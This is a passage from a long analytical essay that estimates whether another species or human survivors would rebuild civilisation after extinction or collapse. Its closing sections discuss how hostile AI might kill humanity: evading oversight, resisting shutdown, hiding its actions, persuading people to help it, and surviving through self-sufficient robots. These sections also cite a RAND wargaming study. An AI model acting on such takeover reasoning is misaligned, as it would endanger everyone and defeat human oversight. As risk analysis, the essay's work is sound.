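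| Only single-celled eukaryotes | Animals and technological intelligence |
| Only bacteria | Eukaryotic cells, animals and technological intelligence |
| Nothing, as on a lifeless planet elsewhere | All five |

The second row does not list large brains as a separate candidate, because they have evolved several times. In slides on the website of MIRI, an AI safety research institute, Shulman points out that the intelligence of octopuses, crows and elephants rules out a hard step to that level of intelligence much after the Cambrian period. He lists three possible explanations for human intelligence. It may evolve fairly easily from that level, it may be a hard step even for an animal as clever as a chimpanzee, or the common ancestor of these animals may, by great luck, have had a kind of brain that evolution could easily extend.

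Only the second explanation makes a successor less likely. If the luck lay in the ancestor's brain, today's animals have inherited the benefit. Shulman and Bostrom caution, however, that a crow or an octopus may solve problems in a way that cannot develop into human-level intelligence, just as a chess program cannot easily learn to do other things. This doubt applies less to apes because their brains are so similar to ours.

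The timing model also limits how many late steps could have been hard. Shulman and Bostrom infer that there was at most one hard step in the 6 million years since humans and chimpanzees shared an ancestor. Suppose there were five hard steps and the last was the appearance of technological humans. The other four could have happened at any time in the previous 4.5 billion years. The chance that any of them fell within the last 6 million years is about half a per cent, rising to about 17 per cent for the roughly 200 million years since the first mammals.

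This counts against one reading of Powell's argument that cumulative culture needed 30 or 40 separate adaptations. The adaptations could not all have been hard steps in Carter's sense, because so many would not have fitted into the last few million years. But the model assumes that a lineage can keep trying until it succeeds. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that it cannot detect quick dead ends, in which an early design takes over and prevents a better one from evolving. If a lineage had only one chance at each of Powell's adaptations, we could not tell from the dates how lucky our ancestors had been.

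Even a single hard step would be enough to make a successor unlikely. Carter took the last hard step to be the emergence of large-brained observers, but his mathematics does not require this. It could instead have been the origin of animals about 600 million years ago, with everything since then comparatively easy. The remaining habitable time fits that account reasonably well too. To choose between the two accounts, we have to rely on direct evidence from animals and early humans, which points to sustained cumulative culture as the most likely late hard step.

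The early steps still affect the comparison with AI takeover through a, the share of resources that aliens would settle. If those steps were hard, a is close to zero and F is close to r·s. Human extinction is then worse, and the difficulty of the last step matters more.

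## How likely is another technological species on Earth after human extinction?

Animals that outlived humanity would already have passed the early hard steps, so r depends mainly on how often such animals take the last one and how long they have to do it. Let λ be the rate at which technological species would arise, per million years, and let T be the number of million years left. In a short interval of length d, the chance that none arises is 1 − λd. There are T/d such intervals, so the chance that none ever arises is (1 − λd) multiplied by itself T/d times, which approaches exp(−λT) as the intervals shrink. The chance of at least one is 1 minus this, which sets an upper limit on r:

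r ≤ 1 − exp(−λT).

It is only an upper limit because r also requires the new civilisation to last. The product λT is the expected number of technological species in the time left. If λT is 1, the chance of at least one such species is 63 per cent, because the actual number could be zero or more than one. If λT is 0.1, the chance is about 10 per cent.

### How much time is left

The philosopher Toby Ord told Big Think that Earth probably has only about 500 million years left for complex life. Most published estimates are longer. Mills and colleagues estimate that land plants, which feed nearly all large land animals, have 1.0 to 1.9 billion years left.

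The Sun is slowly growing brighter, and the heat can kill plants directly. Warmth also speeds up the reactions by which rock removes carbon dioxide from the air, which plants need to grow. If these reactions respond strongly to temperature, plants will run out of carbon dioxide, but if the response is weak, they will live longer and eventually overheat.

Graham, Halevy and Abbot (2024), in *Substantial extension of the lifetime of the terrestrial biosphere*, list a dozen earlier estimates of how much longer land plants will survive. One from 1982 was 100 million years, one from 2000 was 500 million, and most of the others were near a billion. Recent data suggest that rock weathering responds weakly to temperature, and assuming this, Graham and colleagues found that plants could last another 1.6 to 1.86 billion years.

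Most of these studies used simple climate models derived from one another, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Haqq-Misra and Wolf (2026), in *Maximum Lifetime of the Vegetative Biosphere*, ran 29 simulations with a three-dimensional model and looked at two extremes. With carbon dioxide fixed at today's level, Earth became too hot for most land plants after 1.68 billion years and for all of them after 1.87 billion. With temperature held constant, carbon dioxide fell below the usual minimum for plants after 1.35 billion years. Cacti and similar plants might survive on a tenth of that minimum, which would extend the limit to 1.84 billion years.

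These are maximum lifetimes, and several things could shorten them. Haqq-Misra and Wolf cite a rival three-dimensional model in which runaway warming begins in about 1.1 billion years. *Seafloor Weathering and Stochastic Outgassing Unlikely to Significantly Shorten the Future Lifespan* (2025) reports that strong chemical weathering of the seabed would shorten the 1.86-billion-year lifetime by nearly 300 million years, and random changes in volcanic activity would shorten it by at most 100 million.

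Earth would probably become uninhabitable for a successor species before it did for plants. In these studies, most plants can survive until the global average temperature reaches 50°C, which no ape could tolerate. Oxygen may also fall too low for large animals before the plants die out. According to *The future life span of Earth's oxygenated atmosphere* (2021), it will stay above 1 per cent of today's level for about 1.08 billion years, but large animals need far more than 1 per cent. Plants in that model are short of carbon dioxide by the end, so if Graham and colleagues are right about weathering, oxygen may last longer too. A billion years is a reasonable central figure for T, and Ord's 500 million is a cautious one.

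Extra time also affects λ a little, as Graham and colleagues point out. In Carter's model, the number of hard steps is roughly the time already used divided by the time remaining. With 4.5 billion years used, the estimate is four or five hard steps if one billion years remain, and two or three if 1.86 billion remain. The fewer hard steps there were, the less likely it is that the last step was hard.

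### Which animals survive

Human ancestors took about 6 million years to go from the last ancestor they shared with chimpanzees to a technological civilisation, 66 million years from the small mammals that survived the asteroid, and about 600 million from the first animals. A period of 500 million years is long enough to repeat the ape stage about 80 times or the mammal stage seven times, but too short to repeat the whole history of animals once. The length of the period therefore matters most if a catastrophe leaves only simple animals. Even if apes survive, another technological species might not evolve, because these times come from the one lineage known to have succeeded, and others could take far longer or never produce one.

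The asteroid that struck 66 million years ago killed nearly every land vertebrate heavier than about 25 kilograms. A similar disaster today would wipe out chimpanzees, gorillas, orangutans and elephants. Crows, parrots, raccoons and many monkeys weigh less, including capuchins, which crack nuts with stones. If they survived, another technological species could evolve from animals that are already intelligent rather than from something like a shrew. But a long winter that destroyed the tropical forests would probably kill most monkeys, whatever they weighed.

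The likelihood also depends on which disasters could kill every human. People live on every continent, store food and can grow more in shelters. An environmental disaster bad enough to kill the last of them would probably have killed most large mammals already. Apes are most likely to survive a disaster that targets people, such as an engineered disease, but even then they catch many human infections. If AI caused the extinction, a successor species would also need the AI to be gone. MacAskill's condition that most other mammals survive is therefore quite hard to meet, and a condition that chimpanzees survive would be even harder to meet.

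### Land, hands and fire

An intelligent animal might still be unable to build an industrial civilisation. *The Oxygen Bottleneck for Technospheres* (Balbi and Frank, 2023) argues that fire is the main physical requirement. Copper melts at 1,083°C and iron at 1,535°C, and early metalworkers reached the temperatures they needed by burning wood and charcoal. Making fired bricks and artificial fertiliser also requires high heat.

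In experiments, paper did not burn in air with less than about 16 per cent oxygen and was unlikely to ignite below 18.5 per cent. Today's air contains 21 per cent. Balbi and Frank set the practical limit for fire at 18 per cent. Animals need much less, and a mammal as small as the smallest alive today could manage on about 12 per cent. A planet with oxygen between these levels could therefore have intelligent animals that never smelt metal.

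Earth may have been such a planet at times. Balbi and Frank cite evidence that oxygen was too low for fire for a few tens of millions of years, around 180 to 200 million years ago. Gaps like this would only slightly shorten a T of 500 million years or more. The final loss of oxygen matters more, because fires would stop burning well before oxygen fell to 1 per cent of today's level.

The need for fire also more or less rules out species that live in water, so octopuses and dolphins would first have to evolve into land animals. Balbi and Frank mention other sources of heat, including focused sunlight and hot springs, but a species can carry burning wood and light new fires wherever trees grow. They add that very small animals may be unable to use sophisticated tools.

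The need for grasping limbs is harder to assess. A technological species must be able to handle tools and materials, for example to strike flint, feed a furnace or swing a hammer. Apes, monkeys and raccoons have hands, and an elephant's trunk can lift a log or pick up a coin. A parrot can hold an object in one foot while working on it with its beak, but it probably couldn't forge metal that way. If primates survive, this requirement is already met, but if only birds survive, suitable limbs would also have to evolve, so λ should be lower.

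### Has it happened before?

Animals have lived on land for about 400 million years. If several species had built civilisations in that time, we would have good reason to think λ was high. Schmidt and Frank (2018) asked in *The Silurian Hypothesis* whether geologists could tell if this had happened.

"The Silurian Hypothesis" (Schmidt and Frank, 2018) concludes that we are unlikely to find objects or fossils from a civilisation more than about 4 million years old. Cities cover less than 1 per cent of Earth's surface, and very little ancient surface is still accessible. Fossils are also rare. Dinosaurs lived for more than 160 million years and left only a few thousand nearly complete skeletons, so a species that existed only as long as ours has could easily have left no fossils.

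Chemical traces spread more widely. Human industry will leave a layer in ocean sediment a few centimetres thick, with unusual carbon, extra metals and signs of sudden warming. But natural events have left similar layers. About 56 million years ago, a huge release of carbon warmed the planet by 5 to 7°C, and most of the chemical changes resemble those expected from human activity. Plastics, synthetic chemicals and plutonium-244 would be more distinctive. Plutonium-244 has a half-life of 81 million years, but only something like a nuclear war would leave enough to detect.

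Wright (2017), in *Prior Indigenous Technological Species*, is more confident that geologists would have noticed a species with an impact like ours, at least within the past few hundred million years. Over billions of years, plate movement destroys almost everything on Earth, so Wright suggests looking under the surface of the Moon or Mars, where structures could last much longer. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026) proposes searching old rock for microplastics and signs of large-scale mining. Schmidt and Frank "strongly doubt" that an earlier industrial civilisation existed.

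Their question has limited relevance to r, because r counts only civilisations that last. Evidence of a vanished civilisation would raise our estimate of λ, but it would also show that one had failed to last.

If there was no earlier civilisation, the highest values of λ are less plausible. Suppose we expect ten technological species in the next 500 million years, or one every 50 million. At that rate, land animals should already have produced about eight, and the chance of none before humans would be about one in 3,000.

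That calculation assumes that early amphibians were as likely to found a civilisation as today's apes, which is hard to believe. If we count only the last 50 million years, assuming that earlier animals had too little brainpower, the expected number is one and the chance of none is 37 per cent. A high λ is then quite compatible with the record. Schmidt and Frank suggest narrowing this down by looking at the brain sizes and social lives of extinct animals and asking which could have led to a civilisation.

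### Averaging over the unknown rate

Biologists usually treat a trait that evolved once as unlikely to evolve again. Mills and colleagues contrast such traits with image-forming eyes, which evolved perhaps 40 times. By that standard, λ is low, because a technological species has evolved only once. But humans may be keeping rivals from evolving, and good problem-solving has evolved repeatedly. This evidence is too weak to estimate λ to within a factor of ten.

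We can instead spread our confidence over several values of λT. The table gives five values equal weight, then halves the weight of the two lowest to show the effect that good evidence of convergence might have.

| Expected number of technological species (λT) | Chance of at least one | Equal weights | Two lowest halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Over 99.9% | 20% | 25% |
| 1 | 63% | 20% | 25% |
| 0.1 | 10% | 20% | 25% |
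| 0.01 | 1% | 20% | 12.5% |
| 0.001 | 0.1% | 20% | 12.5% |
| **Average chance** | | **0.35** | **0.43** |

We should average the chances, not the rates. The five values of λT average 2.2, and putting that into the formula would give a chance of 0.89. This is far too high, because a world where we expect ten successors cannot make up for one where we expect almost none.

The weights are illustrative. Biology gives no reason to stop the list at exactly 0.001, and adding 0.0001 with the same weight would lower the first average from 0.35 to 0.29. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues had the same problem with very long waiting times. The reason to stop somewhere near 0.001 is that surviving apes or crows would have much less left to evolve than the first cells did, but this is a judgement.

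The same method shows how much the other uncertainties matter:

- **Time.** If the five values describe the next 500 million years and T is really 1.5 billion, each value triples and the average rises from 0.35 to 0.45. Tripling the time has about as much effect as the evidence of convergence did in the table.
- **Survivors.** If only simple animals survive and this makes every value ten times lower, the average is 0.15. The factor of ten is a guess.
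- **Lasting.** Multiplying the chance of a successor by its chance of survival, as Tonn did, is right if there is only one attempt. If a failed civilisation leaves other animals free to try, and half of all civilisations last, we should halve λT instead. The average then falls to 0.29, whereas simple multiplication would give 0.17.

Anyone who lowers r because successors might destroy themselves should not lower s, the value of their future, for the same reason.

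If most mammals survive, a range of about 0.2 to 0.55 for r seems reasonable. The low end doubles the weight of the two lowest rates and assumes that half of all civilisations last. The high end halves the weight of those rates, triples the time and assumes that every civilisation lasts. If only simple animals survive, the same assumptions give about 0.06 to 0.3. These ranges are for the average, and the value in any one world may be more extreme. With equal weights, 94 per cent of the average comes from the two highest rates, so a value of 0.35 mostly reflects uncertainty about whether a successor is likely or almost impossible.

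### Why MacAskill and Ord disagree

MacAskill was cautious in his 2022 book about whether another technological species would evolve after human extinction, but in 2025 he put the chance at "more than 50%". In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, he presents the later figure as his impression and cites only the 2022 book in support, so new biological evidence does not explain the change. Ord told Big Think that the possibility of something re-evolving is a real safety net, "but it's a much smaller chance than people imagine". The article's writer disagrees, calling the return of intelligence an overwhelmingly safe bet.

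The time left explains little of this difference. Ord allows about 500 million years and MacAskill allows hundreds of millions, but even tripling the time adds only about 0.1 to the average in the example. Their assumptions about which species survive may explain more. MacAskill's figure applies only if most other mammals survive, while Ord was speaking of human extinction more generally. An average over milder and harsher extinctions would be below MacAskill's figure even if they agreed about every animal's chances of leading to a technological species.

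Part of the disagreement may also be only apparent, because Ord gave no number. Someone who is almost certain there would be a successor, as the article's writer is, would find 40 per cent a much smaller chance than they had imagined. Ord's remark is consistent with an estimate of either 40 per cent or 1 per cent.

The remaining disagreement must be about λ, and therefore about how hard it is for a clever, social animal to develop cumulative culture that keeps growing. In the example with five rates, the average is 0.58 without the two lowest rates, which fits MacAskill's estimate, and 0.04 without the two highest, which would justify a pessimistic reading of Ord. The animal studies make the lowest rates less plausible but don't exclude them. The long wait before humans is evidence against the highest rate, unless earlier animals had no real chance of developing such a culture. On this evidence,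 MacAskill's "more than 50%" is near the top of the reasonable range, even for the mild extinctions it describes.

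## Would the survivors of a collapse rebuild technological civilisation?

Evolution has produced only one technological species, but humans have built civilisations in several parts of the world, often without contact between them. These histories are the best evidence about c, the chance that the survivors of a collapse would rebuild.

### Farming, cities, writing and metal

Until about 12,000 years ago, everybody lived by hunting, fishing and gathering. The table gives the number of places where people probably made each later advance independently. The dates are approximate, and archaeologists dispute some of the cases.

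| Advance | Separate origins | Earliest dates |
|---|---|---|
| Farming | At least six | Near East, about 11,000 years ago; China, Mexico and the Andes, 9,000 to 10,000; New Guinea, about 7,000; eastern North America, about 5,000 |
| Cities | At least four | Mesopotamia, about 6,000 years ago; China, about 5,000; Peru, 2,000 to 5,000, depending on what counts as a city; Mexico, about 2,500 |
| Writing | Three or four | Mesopotamia, about 5,500 years ago; China, about 3,300; Mexico, about 2,500; possibly Egypt, about 5,200 |
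| Smelting metal | At least two | Near East and south-eastern Europe, about 7,000 years ago; the Andes, about 3,000 |

Egypt is a doubtful case because, according to the *End Notes* to *What We Owe the Future*, the Mesopotamian city of Uruk inspired the development of writing across the region.

The Americas and Eurasia come close to a controlled experiment. People reached the Americas before anyone farmed, and rising seas flooded the land route from Siberia about 11,000 years ago. The two populations then had almost no contact until 1492. When Spanish soldiers reached Mexico in 1519, they nevertheless found kings, taxes, markets, schools, written records and a capital larger than any city in Spain.

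The American societies took longer. Their large cities mostly came thousands of years after Mesopotamia's, they never smelted iron, and people in Mexico used wheels on toys but not for transport. One likely reason is that the Americas had few large animals suitable for domestication. The comparison suggests that people tend to develop farming and cities, but not that they do so on a fixed schedule.

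After some 300,000 years without farming, *Homo sapiens* began to farm in many places within about 6,000 years. The researcher Luisa Rodriguez discusses this in *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would cause technological stagnation?*, a draft from 2019 and 2020 published later with a warning that parts were probably wrong. The leading explanation is that crops needed the stable, mild climate that followed the last glacial period. Rodriguez therefore expected survivors to return to farming within years if the climate allowed it.

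Jehn (2024), who studies how societies collapse, is less sure, because people went without farming for so long. Archaeologists have found no farms from an earlier warm period about 125,000 years ago, so a good climate was probably not enough. But people then may have lacked modern language or large enough populations. Survivors of a modern collapse would have modern language and would know that farming is possible.

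Jehn also estimated how long each stage takes under good conditions, for a total of roughly 5,000 years from foraging to modern industry, with a range of 3,400 to 8,500. One study of ancient populations found that most declines lasted 100 to 500 years and the longest about 2,000. Another compared 23 regional histories and found that societies typically took about 2,500 years to go from simple to complex. Jehn added about 500 years for industrialisation.

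### One Industrial Revolution

Industry based on machines and fossil fuels began only once, in eighteenth-century Britain. As with the evolution of technology, a single origin does not necessarily mean that industry was hard to develop. Trade already connected much of the world, so British methods spread before anyone else had time to invent their own. The isolated Americas could have developed industry independently, but *What We Owe the Future* notes that they were not close to doing so in 1500. Their cities started later, so their lack of industry is only weak evidence that industry was unlikely.

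Rodriguez describes three views among historians and economists:

- **Large markets were enough.** Industry needed a growing population that could afford to buy goods. On this view, several earlier societies could have industrialised, and it was bad luck that none did.
- **Resources were also essential.** Industry was possible only for societies with abundant materials, such as Rome or the European colonial empires.
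- **Britain had a rare combination.** It had markets, colonies and coal, but also educated inventors, a culture that rewarded innovation, and high wages alongside cheap energy, which made it profitable to replace workers with machines.

Supporters of the first view point to Rome, which had extensive trade, property rights and rising coal production, and especially to China under the Northern Song dynasty (960–1127). The Chinese had printing, blast furnaces, the magnetic compass and water-powered textile machines. Official registers listed 6.2 million households in 980 and 17.5 million in 1101, and farm output grew even faster than the population. Growth stalled by the mid-thirteenth century as the dynasty fell. We cannot tell whether war interrupted an industrial revolution or whether China still lacked something that Britain later had.

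Rodriguez expressed this disagreement as two estimates of the time from farming to industry. The central estimate was an average of 10,000 years. The pessimistic estimate was 90,000 years, which assumes that only one in ten reruns of history would have industrialised as soon as ours did.

Industrialisation began about 10,000 years after farming, which favours the shorter average wait. If industrialisation has the same chance of happening each year, that timing is nearly four times as likely with the shorter average as with the longer one. The observer selection effect undermines this kind of argument for hard steps, but not for industrialisation. Humans could probably have survived for several hundred thousand years without industry, so people wondering about it could easily have lived much later in history.

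### Why this evidence applies mainly to humans

The people who invented farming in Mexico and China had the same kind of brain and hands, as well as language and cumulative culture, all of which their ancestors had acquired before the populations separated. They started from almost the same place, as did the Aldabra rails that twice lost the ability to fly. The invention of farming in both places is therefore weak evidence about whether animals with a different starting point would invent it.

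The survivors of a collapse would start from that same place, so the evidence is well suited to estimating c. For another species, it bears only on what happens after cumulative culture has evolved. Suppose the history of farming and cities raises the chance that a species with such a culture builds a civilisation from 0.6 to 0.9. Human survivors already have cumulative culture, so their chance rises by the full 0.3. If apes have only a 0.2 chance of developing it, their chance of building a civilisation rises from 0.12 to 0.18.

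### People, crops, books and scrap metal

Recovery first requires that enough people survive. In a companion post from 2020 on whether a collapse could directly cause extinction, Rodriguez estimated that a population needs at least 100 to 1,000 people for enough genetic variety. Rodriguez thought extinction was fairly unlikely even if a catastrophe killed 99.99 per cent of humanity and left 800,000 people, but that it would become more likely than not somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000 survivors.

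The main reason for this optimism is that survivors would live in many scattered groups. Suppose there are 800 groups of 10,000 people, and each has a 99 per cent chance of dying out. If their fates are independent, the chance that every group dies out is 0.99⁸⁰⁰, or about one in 3,000. The danger is much greater if they all face the same threat, such as a lasting change in the climate.

If 99 per cent of people died, about as many would remain as were alive in 2500 BC, when cities already existed. But *What We Owe the Future* cautions that shrinking to that population is different from growing to it. A weight of 20 kilograms can be healthy for a six-year-old but would be fatal for an adult.

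Survivors would inherit crops that took early farmers thousands of years to breed. Many farmers now plant hybrids, whose saved seed gives uneven and usually poorer harvests, so survivors would need older varieties from seed banks or from farmers who still save their own seed. Developing countries have about 475 million small farms, so many survivors would already know how to grow food by hand.

Survivors would also have books. Rodriguez counts 2.6 million libraries, including about 80,000 in countries that have very dry regions and would probably stay out of a nuclear war. Paper can last for centuries in a dry climate. A book on germs or crop rotation could save people generations of trial and error, though surgery and metalwork also require practice that books cannot replace.

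Past societies have lost skills, sometimes despite having examples to study. Europeans largely stopped making Roman-style concrete for many centuries, although the Pantheon was still standing. After the sea separated Tasmania from Australia about 12,000 years ago, Tasmanians gradually stopped making bone tools and apparently stopped eating fish. Small populations are especially likely to lose skills, because they have few experts and even fewer pupils who surpass them.

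Ruined cities would contain plenty of refined metal. Survivors would still need furnaces to melt it, but they could put off searching for ore and learning to smelt it. Finding some objects would save much more work, such as a precise metal screw, which machines can use to cut more screws. Craftsmen spent 200 to 300 years perfecting the first one.

### Coal, oil and a damaged climate

People have already mined much of the coal that was easiest to reach. The forum post *Irrecoverable collapse* argues that a second civilisation therefore could not industrialise the same way the first did. Its author is unsure whether charcoal could replace coal.

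There is still a lot of accessible coal, though. North Antelope Rochelle, a surface mine in the United States, produced about 100 million tons in 2018, twice as much as all of Britain produced in 1850. According to the end notes to MacAskill's book, the world's surface coal contained 7,800 exajoules of energy in 2010. That is slightly more than the roughly 7,400 exajoules the world got from all fossil fuels between 1800 and 1980. The more immediate problem may be that survivors would live far from the large mines. Supplies could also run out if civilisation collapsed several times.

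The Long Now Foundation's *How hard would it be to restart civilization from scratch* reports that Lewis Dartnell, who wrote *The Knowledge*, a guide to rebuilding civilisation, thinks industrialisation without any fossil fuels might be possible but would be extremely difficult. Wind and water could generate electricity, but passages quoted in Isegoria's *Can civilisation reboot without fossil fuels?* describe heat for industry as a harder problem. Mirrors that concentrate sunlight struggle to reach the temperature of a blast furnace, so people would need something to burn.

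Charcoal is the best candidate to replace coal. It burns hotter, and Brazil already uses it to make iron, an example that Rashmee's *Re-making a post-apocalyptic world sans fossil fuels?* takes from Dartnell. Engineers in nineteenth-century France and Austria also tried to build a modern iron and steel industry on wood. According to La Vie des idées, coal replaced wood because transport became cheaper and trade freer, which suggests that the reason was price rather than technical failure. Charcoal production needs a lot of forest, so it would suit a small population much better than a large one.

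Oil matters less for getting started, since Britain industrialised long before cars existed. Survivors could run some engines on alcohol or on gas from heated wood, as many Europeans did during the world wars.

A damaged climate is the more worrying obstacle, and the main reason Rodriguez later became more pessimistic than in the draft. The extra warmth could last for hundreds of thousands of years. If it made farming much harder, the knowledge in books might not be enough for survivors to rebuild.

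What We Owe the Future's *Climate Change Longtermism* (2023) puts the most likely warming under current policies at about 2.7°C. It estimates that recoverable fossil fuels contain 1 to 3 trillion tonnes of carbon, and says it is hard to imagine people burning all of it. Burning 3 trillion tonnes would add about 6°C, according to the method in MacAskill's notes. North America, Europe and China would stay below the temperatures that kill the major crops even with 15°C of warming, according to the same notes. Heat alone is therefore unlikely to end farming everywhere, but droughts and unpredictable weather could still keep harvests poor.

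### How likely is recovery?

| Source | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Rodriguez, with a low rate of natural extinction | 97 to 99.99 per cent |
| Rodriguez, with a long wait for industry and a high rate of natural extinction | 32 to 93 per cent |
| MacAskill, as one reader remembers his estimate | About 95 per cent with accessible coal and 90 per cent without |
| Jehn | Recovery to a pre-industrial level likely, anything beyond it quite uncertain |

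Other estimates are similarly hopeful. A commenter on *Should we buy coal mines?*, a post about MacAskill's proposal to buy a mine and leave its coal in the ground, put the chance of no industrial recovery at 5 per cent. Haydn Belfield, whose summary of a book chapter on the subject appears under *What If 99% of Humanity Vanished?*, considers permanent collapse unlikely. Ladish (2020), in *Update on civilizational collapse research*, expected recovery within decades or a couple of centuries. But these writers come from the same small community and partly rely on one another's work. *Fruit picking as an existential risk* says that people in this field often treat recovery as trivial without much argument.

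Rodriguez's figures come from a race between industry and natural extinction. Let W be the average wait for industry and E the average time before a natural disaster kills everyone. If both have a constant chance of happening each year, industry comes first with probability

E / (E + W).

If E is 870,000 years, an estimate based on the survival of the genus *Homo*, the chance of recovery is 91 per cent even with the pessimistic wait of 90,000 years. The lowest figure in the table uses an E of only 14,000 years, which is almost certainly too short given how long *Homo sapiens* has already lasted. An E of 87,000 years is a more reasonable pessimistic choice, and it gives a 49 per cent chance with the same wait.

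Rodriguez also expected the inheritance from the old civilisation to make recovery between 3 and 90 times as fast. Most of that speed-up depends on a guess that surviving institutions and values, such as trust in the scientific method, would make progress 5 to 10 times as fast. Without that factor, the others multiply to between about 0.5 and 9, so a second industrialisation could be slower than the first.

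The race also assumes that people will industrialise eventually if they live long enough, but exhausted fuel or a bad climate could make industry impossible however long they live. A range of 0.8 to 0.95 for c seems reasonable if tens of millions of people survive, and it should be lower if only thousands do. The low end allows for about a one in five chance that some obstacle is permanent or that the survivors die out before industrialising.

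### When AI caused the collapse

The cause of a collapse eventually fades after a pandemic or a nuclear war, but hostile AI systems might keep operating. If they controlled the world, the outcome would be a takeover, but weaker systems could still attack power stations or factories whenever people rebuilt them. They could also threaten many groups of survivors at once, so the calculation that treats 800 groups as independent would no longer apply. A 10 per cent chance that such systems permanently prevented recovery would lower a c of 0.9 to 0.81.

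Knowledge of how to build AI might survive too. The weights of existing models would probably not last, because most storage devices fail within decades unless someone copies the data. The main ideas take up much less space and are described in thousands of books and papers. Survivors could not use these ideas without advanced chips, which come from a few factories with suppliers in many countries. But once they could make such chips again, they would already know which methods work. They might therefore reach dangerous AI sooner after industrialising than we did, leaving less time to develop laws and safety research.

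A collapse would also be evidence that civilisations like ours are fragile. In an example from MacAskill's notes, there is a 90 per cent chance that the risk of collapse at our level of technology is 1 per cent per century, and a 10 per cent chance that it is 40 per cent. The average risk is about 5 per cent. If a collapse happens, the probability of the higher risk rises to 82 per cent, and the expected risk for a recovered civilisation rises to about 33 per cent per century.

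This need not make the recovered society's prospects much worse than those of a society that narrowly avoided the same collapse. MacAskill's point that worlds in need of saving tend to be worse than average applies to both societies. So only the changes caused by the collapse itself should lower k, the value of the future after recovery.

Suppose a society that avoids collapse has a 20 per cent chance of later losing control to AI, that losing control would leave nothing of value, and that its future is otherwise as good as the recovered society's. If the recovered society's risk is 30 per cent, k is 0.7/0.8, or about 0.88. If the memory of the disaster makes people more careful and cuts that risk to 10 per cent, k is about 1.13.

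The survivors might refuse to build AI again. Rodriguez doubts that a general rejection of technology would last, because every group of survivors would have to agree and the benefits of breaking the agreement would be obvious. People would give up less under a ban on only the most dangerous AI, but it would have to last until the chips needed for that AI existed again, which might be thousands of years after everyone who remembered the collapse had died.

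### Would the recovered society have better values?

MacAskill expects a collapse to leave people less democratic and less trusting. The history of farming societies supports this worry. According to the notes to *What We Owe the Future*, many of these societies enslaved about 10 to 20 per cent of their people, and at the end of the eighteenth century over three quarters of humanity lived in slavery, serfdom or some similar condition. If survivors spent thousands of years as farmers under kings, they might reach the industrial age with similar values and then use AI to make those values permanent.

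A quick recovery would be less damaging. Rodriguez notes that religions and political institutions often outlast tools and buildings, so people who rebuilt within a few centuries might keep much of today's morality. A high c and a high k tend to go together because whatever speeds up recovery also leaves less time for values to decay.

Some of what a collapse destroys may also deserve to go. *Goliath's Curse*, a book by Luke Kemp, describes civilisations as hierarchies whose rulers take more and more wealth and power, according to Grist. Kemp writes that a peasant in Spain might hardly have noticed the fall of Rome. Rome's fall is a poor guide to a modern collapse, because most people now depend on distant farms and power stations. The hierarchies also returned after Rome fell, so a collapse does not reliably produce a fairer society.

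Ladish found it unclear whether a recovered civilisation would face more or less existential risk than ours. A k between about 0.7 and 1.1 reflects that uncertainty. Values above 1 mean only that the recovered civilisation would do better with the long-run future than ours would, and they exclude the billions of deaths before recovery.

### Why convergence matters less here

Evidence about other species affects the loss from collapse only because the survivors might never rebuild. Suppose c and k are both 0.85, and the evidence for convergence raises the fallback value F from 0.07 to 0.75. The loss from extinction falls by 0.68, from 0.93 to 0.25, but the loss from collapse falls by only 0.10, from about 0.27 to 0.17. If so few people survived that c was 0.5, the loss from collapse would fall by 0.34.

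F may also be lower after a failed recovery than after sudden extinction, because humans who lived for another million years as hunters or farmers would keep blocking rivals and might wipe out the most likely successors.

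## Would an AI that destroyed humanity outlast it?

If AI systems killed every human, another species could replace us only if those systems then stopped working. Today's systems would stop, because people run the power stations, make the chips and repair the machines.

### Destroying humanity and surviving without it

Ajeya Cotra, who works for the AI evaluation group METR, calls a population of AI systems self-sufficient if it could go on copying itself indefinitely after every human died (Cotra 2026, *Self-sufficient AI*). In her post for the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, she writes that robots would have to maintain the power supply and the buildings that house the chips. To grow, the AI population would also have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips and build new data centres.

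Riché argues that AI will be able to destroy humanity before it can do so and reliably survive. Some of the abilities that make AI dangerous seem unrelated to industry. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists what AI would have to do much better before humans could lose control of it, including planning over long periods, evading oversight and resisting shutdown. An AI could do all of these without being able to run a chip factory.

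Destroying humanity and then surviving without it can't be easier than destroying humanity alone, so Riché is right about the order in which AI would gain these abilities, but it may gain both at the same time. If companies automate mines, chip factories and power stations before any AI could defeat humanity, every AI capable of destroying us will also be able to survive without us.

Riché gives two other reasons why an AI might not found a lasting civilisation. AI systems that fought each other might have to act within seconds or milliseconds. Many models perform better when they have longer to reason, so they could blunder, although they might prepare plans in advance. Developers may also train AI systems not to value their own survival or long-term influence. A misaligned AI may not have learned this, but if it had, it might destroy humanity without caring what happened to itself. It might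 also survive but never expand, leaving most of space empty even if no other species could take over Earth.

### RAND's study of extinction

The RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, published a study in May 2025 of whether AI could kill every human, without asking whether it would try. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* His team hypothesised that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and widely spread.

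A scientist, an engineer and a mathematician then tried to prove this wrong by examining nuclear war, disease and climate change. They concluded that it would be very hard, but not impossible, for AI to cause extinction. None of their scenarios could happen by accident. An AI would need the goal of causing extinction, control of important physical systems, and the ability both to persuade people to help it and to hide what it was doing. It would also have to keep working without humans so that it could act against those who survived the initial disaster. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the report as saying that, in one scenario, the infrastructure AI relies on "would almost certainly shut down" once enough people had died.

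This makes it less likely that an AI would kill everyone and then break down. If an AI attacked while it still needed human workers, it would probably break down while scattered groups of people were still alive. The result would be a collapse, and the future would depend mainly on c, the chance that the survivors rebuild. The damage would cause extinction only if it kept getting worse after the AI had stopped. A ruined climate might do that, but it would also kill many of the animals that could replace us.

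In *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* (2025), the Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns on these dangers, argued that a superhuman AI need not limit itself to the three threats RAND considered, and that conquerors seldom need to kill everyone. The Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people. An AI that gained control in a similar way could kill the remaining humans whenever it liked. This is a good reason to think extinction is easier than RAND suggests, but only for an AI that stays in control, and such an AI would outlast humanity.

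### Would a capable AI wait?

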